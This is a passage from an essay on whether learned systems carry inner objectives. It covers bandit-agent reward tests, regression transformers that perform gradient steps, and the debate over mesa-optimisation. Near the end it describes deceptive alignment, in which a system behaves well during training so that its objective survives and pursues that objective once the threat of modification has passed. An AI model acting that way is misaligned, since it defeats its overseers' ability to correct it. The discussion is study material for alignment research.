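| The payment moves, but both signals stay | The lever that used to pay | The lever that used to pay |

A frozen agent can learn about the reward only through its inputs, so it cannot follow the reward under the third change, where no input reveals it. This failure does not show that the agent's goal differs from the designers'.

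An agent can also follow the number without having it as a goal. The agent with a single count would look like a reward-seeker in the first two tests, although it only repeats actions that were followed by a 1. A stricter test would add a switch that sets the number to 1 without any payment, and would let the agent see what the switch does before it can use it. An agent that plans to keep the number high should use the switch as soon as it can. One that treats the number as evidence about the levers should leave the switch alone, and one that only repeats rewarded actions should ignore the switch until it has pressed it by accident. The outer training would have to include other devices whose effects the agent learns by watching. Otherwise, a failure to use the switch might only mean that the agent cannot learn by watching.

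Published bandit experiments address parts of this question. In 2016, Wang and colleagues removed only the reward input, and performance dropped to chance on every bandit task. This shows that the agent had no other source of information about the payments. The drop is not evidence of a goal, because no policy could do better than chance when nothing it observes depends on which lever is better. In the 2018 experiments with fluctuating bandits, the reward moved from lever to lever while the weights were frozen, but the reward input changed with the payment, so the two explanations predict the same behaviour.

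The same questions arise for in-context reinforcement learning in language models, where a prompt lists earlier attempts with their scores and the model has to produce a better one. Suppose the prompt contains ten slogans, and the shorter ones have higher scores. If the model writes an even shorter slogan, it may be trying to raise the score, or it may be continuing a document in which later attempts score higher, as a good conditional model would. Shuffling the attempts removes that trend, and reversing the scores shows whether the model uses them. The second check matters because some of the older models that Min and colleagues tested lost little accuracy when every label in the prompt was wrong.

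The experimenter should also change what the numbers mean. If the model raises numbers labelled points and lowers numbers labelled errors, its objective came from the prompt. It would be evidence for an objective in the weights if the model kept the same tendency across labels and instructions, such as raising any number called a reward even when the user asked for something else.

One experiment from 2025 illustrates the case where the prompt supplies the objective, though it uses regression targets instead of rewards. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and Earle (2025), in *Convergence Dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned Objectives*, took linear self-attention networks trained to perform gradient steps on a squared error. Two of these agents took turns to revise the same estimate, each with a prompt that defined a different target. With small steps and one dimension, the estimate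 settles near

$$\frac{\lambda_W w^* + \lambda_U u^*}{\lambda_W + \lambda_U}$$

where $w^*$ and $u^*$ are the two targets and each $\lambda$ measures how strongly that agent's examples pull on the estimate. With targets of 2 and 6 and equal pulls, it settles at 4. If the first agent's pull is three times as strong, it settles at 3. The trained networks matched the predicted errors.

Cosentino and colleagues also report that runs with GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI language model, on regression problems were consistent with their theory. They had no access to the model's activations, so these runs don't show that it takes gradient steps. In the small networks, where the update is known, outer training determined the kind of error that an agent reduces, and the prompt determined the target. The objective that the network "has" therefore depends on whether we consider its weights alone or together with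 a prompt.

### The four senses applied

The answer also depends on which of the four meanings of "carries an objective" someone has in mind. The table lists a judgement for each kind of learner.

| Learner | Inner loss | Prior | Bias from the training criterion | Goal about the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer trained on regression | Good evidence in simple cases | Yes | Yes, for example in its step sizes | Nothing suggests one |
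| Language model learning from a prompt | Unsettled | Approximately, on simple tasks | Likely, but hard to isolate | Needs separate tests |
| Learned optimiser | A person supplies it | Yes, for example in how far it shrinks weights | Strong evidence | Nothing suggests one |
| Learned reinforcement-learning rule | Yes, outer training writes it | Yes | Yes | Possible in the agent it trains |
| Bandit agent | Not needed to explain it | Yes | Yes | The reward tests would bear on it |

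The criterion affects the bandit agent partly through discounting, which makes later rewards count for less in outer training. In one 2016 experiment, Wang and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.8, so a reward five pulls away counted about a third as much as an immediate one. An agent trained this way gains little from exploring a lever whose rewards come much later. The agent might look impatient, but training could build that behaviour into its policy without any representation of future reward.

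### Squared error as a model of a dangerous goal

Some AI safety researchers saw the first results on gradient descent in transformers as a demonstration of mesa-optimisation. Others objected that a squared error on the numbers in a prompt has little in common with the goals that had worried people. They argued that most functions are safe to optimise, and that reducing this loss gives the network no reason to acquire resources or resist correction, because it scores how well an internal model fits the data rather than how outputs affect the world.

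A second objection was that these networks contain no optimiser that could be given a different objective. A linear attention layer computes one particular function, which happens to be a gradient step on squared error. On the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a step at rate 0.1 predicts 3.0 for the query 3. The same step on the sum of absolute errors would predict 0.9, but the layer has no component that an experimenter could change to switch losses. The critics argued that if this counts as optimisation, so does any program, since one can always invent a loss that its behaviour minimises.

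The second objection is slightly overstated. In the small networks, the squared error predicts behaviour on new prompts, whereas an invented loss would not. The ability to change objectives is also a matter of degree, since the agents of Cosentino and colleagues can take a new target from the prompt but not a new kind of loss. Ordinary gradient descent is an optimiser by anyone's definition even though it does not seek power, so the 2019 definition never required a dangerous goal.

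The first objection is stronger. Its opponents could reply that the results at least weaken one reason for doubting mesa-optimisation, the belief that training would never produce an internal optimisation algorithm or would always produce something simpler. But they would need a separate argument to show that training is more likely to produce an objective about the world than one about fitting data. One participant in the discussion predicted that researchers would find objectives about the world in Decision Transformers, which learn from records of actions and rewards and then choose actions to reach a requested total reward.

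The inner loss of a regression transformer differs most from the objective in deceptive alignment, the most serious case that Hubinger and colleagues describe. A deceptively aligned system behaves well during training so that its objective will survive, then pursues that objective once the threat of modification has passed. To do this, it needs an objective that extends beyond the current episode, some knowledge of the training process, and an expectation that training will end. The regression transformer meets none of these conditions, and its inner loss lasts only as long as the prompt.

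A language model could meet some of these conditions without an internal squared error, since its training text includes accounts of how people train language models. After learning to predict text, many current models also undergo reinforcement learning, which scores actions by their results. For these models, tests that separate the reward from the cues that usually accompany it would give better evidence about goals than a search for gradient steps.
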